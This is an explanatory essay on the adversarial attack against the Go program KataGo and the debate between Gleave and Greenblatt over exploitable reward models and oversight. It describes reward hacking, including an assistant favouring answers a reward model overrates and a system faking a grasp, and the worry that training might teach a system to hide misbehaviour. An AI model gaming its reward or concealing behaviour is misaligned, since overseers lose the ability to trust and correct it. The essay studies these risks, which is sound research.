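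All the measurements come from image models. Salvatore and colleagues leave language models to future work, though they think it likely that a vast number of gibberish sequences would make a language model predict any given next token. They also warn that getting AI systems to act on human values across all possible inputs may be even harder than getting them to see as people do. This warning relies on an analogy, since a classifier has no goals. The measurements support the premise that image classifiers learned something other than human categories, but they are not evidence about any system's goals.

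### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

A flaw in one AI system's judgement can become a flaw in the goal of a system it oversees. In its July 2023 article on the KataGo attack, FAR AI concluded that a capable system is not necessarily robust, and warned that this could cause trouble when one AI system oversees another. Adam Gleave had made that argument in March in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*.

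Developers often train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model rates highly. This further training is a search for highly rated answers, so if the reward model has exploitable errors, the search will tend to find them even without an attacker. The assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking.

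The agenda cites signs that this happens. Reward models for language have given high ratings to gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour. Human judges can be fooled too. In one case, a system learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

Gleave gave subjective ratings of how likely the system in training is to exploit its helper under different methods.

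| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Improving an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
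| Auditing with separate tests or tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In this argument, KataGo corresponds to the judge. Its network is right about almost every ordinary position, but the adversary shows that a search against such a judge can find its errors. The argument therefore doesn't depend on KataGo having a wrong goal. Gleave accepted that most adversarial errors look like incompetence and that incompetent systems are unlikely to endanger humanity. He took such errors as a sign that, all else being equal, very powerful AI was further away. He was mainly concerned that a capable system could become misaligned by exploiting a weak judge. He was also concerned that an aligned but exploitable system might be unable to restrain hostile people or other AI systems.

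An exploitable judge does not always produce a dangerous system. Gleave gives the example of a reward model for a self-driving car that awards 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. It also mistakenly awards 3 points for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. A car trained on these rewards would do something nobody wanted, but the worst result would be a delay. The harm depends on which mistakes the judge makes, so showing that it makes some mistake is not enough to determine how harmful the system would be.

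It also matters when researchers solve robustness, which for Gleave meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. If they solve it before AI transforms the economy, most of the exploits will occur while people can still check the work themselves. If they solve it later or never, a very capable system may train against a judge that nobody can reliably correct.

Vulnerability could make a misaligned system less dangerous. A commenter on the agenda suggested that people might jailbreak such a system into revealing that it had broken into a server. Gleave agreed that this could be useful, but thought it might not work for long, because advanced systems would eventually repair their own weaknesses.

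### Whether human feedback can correct the judge

A critic whom Gleave addressed as Ryan, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubted that exploitable reward models were a serious problem. The critic argued that when the assistant learns to exploit an error in the reward model, people see some of the resulting answers and mark them down, and the reward model learns from their ratings. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the answers the assistant currently gives. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more human feedback.

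Greenblatt expected this cost to stay manageable because larger models seemed to learn more from each human judgement and companies had commercial reasons to improve this further. He thought a hacked reward model would usually make a product less useful, not dangerous. He also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on human preferences without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this method hides the problem instead of removing it, but was not confident.

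In his first reply, Gleave argued that the extra feedback could be enormous if the reward model generalised badly from each correction. Suppose the model's errors depend on 20 yes-or-no features of an answer. A few dozen corrections might be enough if it learns the effect of each feature separately, but people would need to make 2²⁰ corrections, or over a million, if they had to correct every combination.

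Gleave later agreed with much of the criticism. He accepted that for ordinary RLHF, the problem amounted to needing more feedback. At worst, he thought, training would move endlessly from one exploit to the next and produce something useless but probably not very dangerous. In practice, he expected it to work with enough human data and some tuning. He still thought the cost could matter, because developers under economic pressure might use less reliable measures of success where good feedback was expensive.

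The nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo are a rough comparison that partly supports each side. Each retrained program soon learned to beat its current adversary, which is the kind of success Greenblatt's argument requires, but the adversary kept finding new ways to win. The rules of Go also determine the correct result of every game.

Nobody has such a verdict for work too complex for people to judge, and Greenblatt and Gleave still disagreed about that case. Greenblatt thought the same reasoning applied to scalable oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Gleave replied that people can't supply the correction if they can't tell that an answer exploits the judge. The best answer he could see for Greenblatt was a judge that learns to reply "I don't know" to suspicious inputs, leaving the oversight method to resolve them. Detecting adversarial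 inputs is itself an unsolved problem, but Gleave thought it might be easier than judging them all correctly.

They also disagreed about what happens after training has rewarded bad behaviour. Gleave worried that later corrections might teach a system to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. Greenblatt saw no reason to think a changing series of exploits would much affect how a system generalises. Gleave later said that the question could go either way and was not central to his view.

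Gleave suggested a procedure that would avoid the problem and measure it. Developers would train a system against the current reward model, ask people to check the results, and correct the reward model. They would then restore the system to its earlier state and retrain it, so that the final version had never been rewarded for the exploit. This would take more human feedback than ordinary RLHF, and the difference would show how much extra feedback the lack of robustness makes necessary. Neither of them cited an experiment of this kind, so their estimates of the extra amount were guesses.

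### Predictions and changes of mind

Another commenter on the KataGo attack considered it a curiosity of mainly academic interest. They thought the large loops were probably the cause and that further training would almost certainly fix the weakness. Someone replied that the absence of further exploits would prove little, because hardly anyone has a reason to look for them in Go. They asked whether the commenter would bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 that researchers would find no new exploits in 50 researcher-years of work. They also asked which systems would be free of such flaws, and by when.

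The 2024 attempts to repair the flaw came close to testing the commenter's prediction. They failed, so the flaw was harder to fix than the commenter expected. The disagreement was also about whether the flaw matters outside Go, and the failed repairs don't show that it does.

Gleave said that the KataGo experiments had led him to expect robustness to improve less with scale than he had before. This change of view concerns capability and robustness, and he did not describe it as being about KataGo's goals.

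Others revised narrower beliefs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had assumed that the adversary was a strong player and that no person could copy its success, and both assumptions were wrong. A commenter who had thought the attack was specific to KataGo withdrew the claim after one of the researchers described the results against other programs. Another commenter said they were "significantly more excited" about Gleave's research, and a third admitted paying too little attention to the subject.

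A commenter who had helped to exploit AlphaZero at Connect Four in 2018 was impressed by the work but not surprised, because neural networks have no useful worst-case guarantees. They expected most readers either to call the result obvious or to dismiss it as a single bug, and suggested getting sceptics to commit to predictions before the next experiment.

In Scientific American in 2024, machine-learning researchers who commented on the failed repairs mostly drew conclusions about reliability. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said the work left "a significant question mark" over how to build agents that people can trust. Zhang's main lesson was that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build. Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst case, and Gleave's team had begun to describe them as "typically superhuman".

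Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to a claim about alignment, calling the Go work some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models "robustly behave as desired". A system can fail to behave as desired because it misjudges a position or because it pursues the wrong goal, and the Go results are evidence only of the first. Nicholas Carlini made the comparison with alignment directly at an AI safety workshop the same year. He said researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial machine learning in ten years and got nowhere, and that his audience had a harder problem and less time.

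Gleave also told the magazine that if researchers couldn't fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they had little prospect of fixing chatbot jailbreaks in the near term. Two years later, attackers could still jailbreak chat assistants, but doing so took far more effort. Go was an imperfect guide to how much progress developers could make elsewhere.
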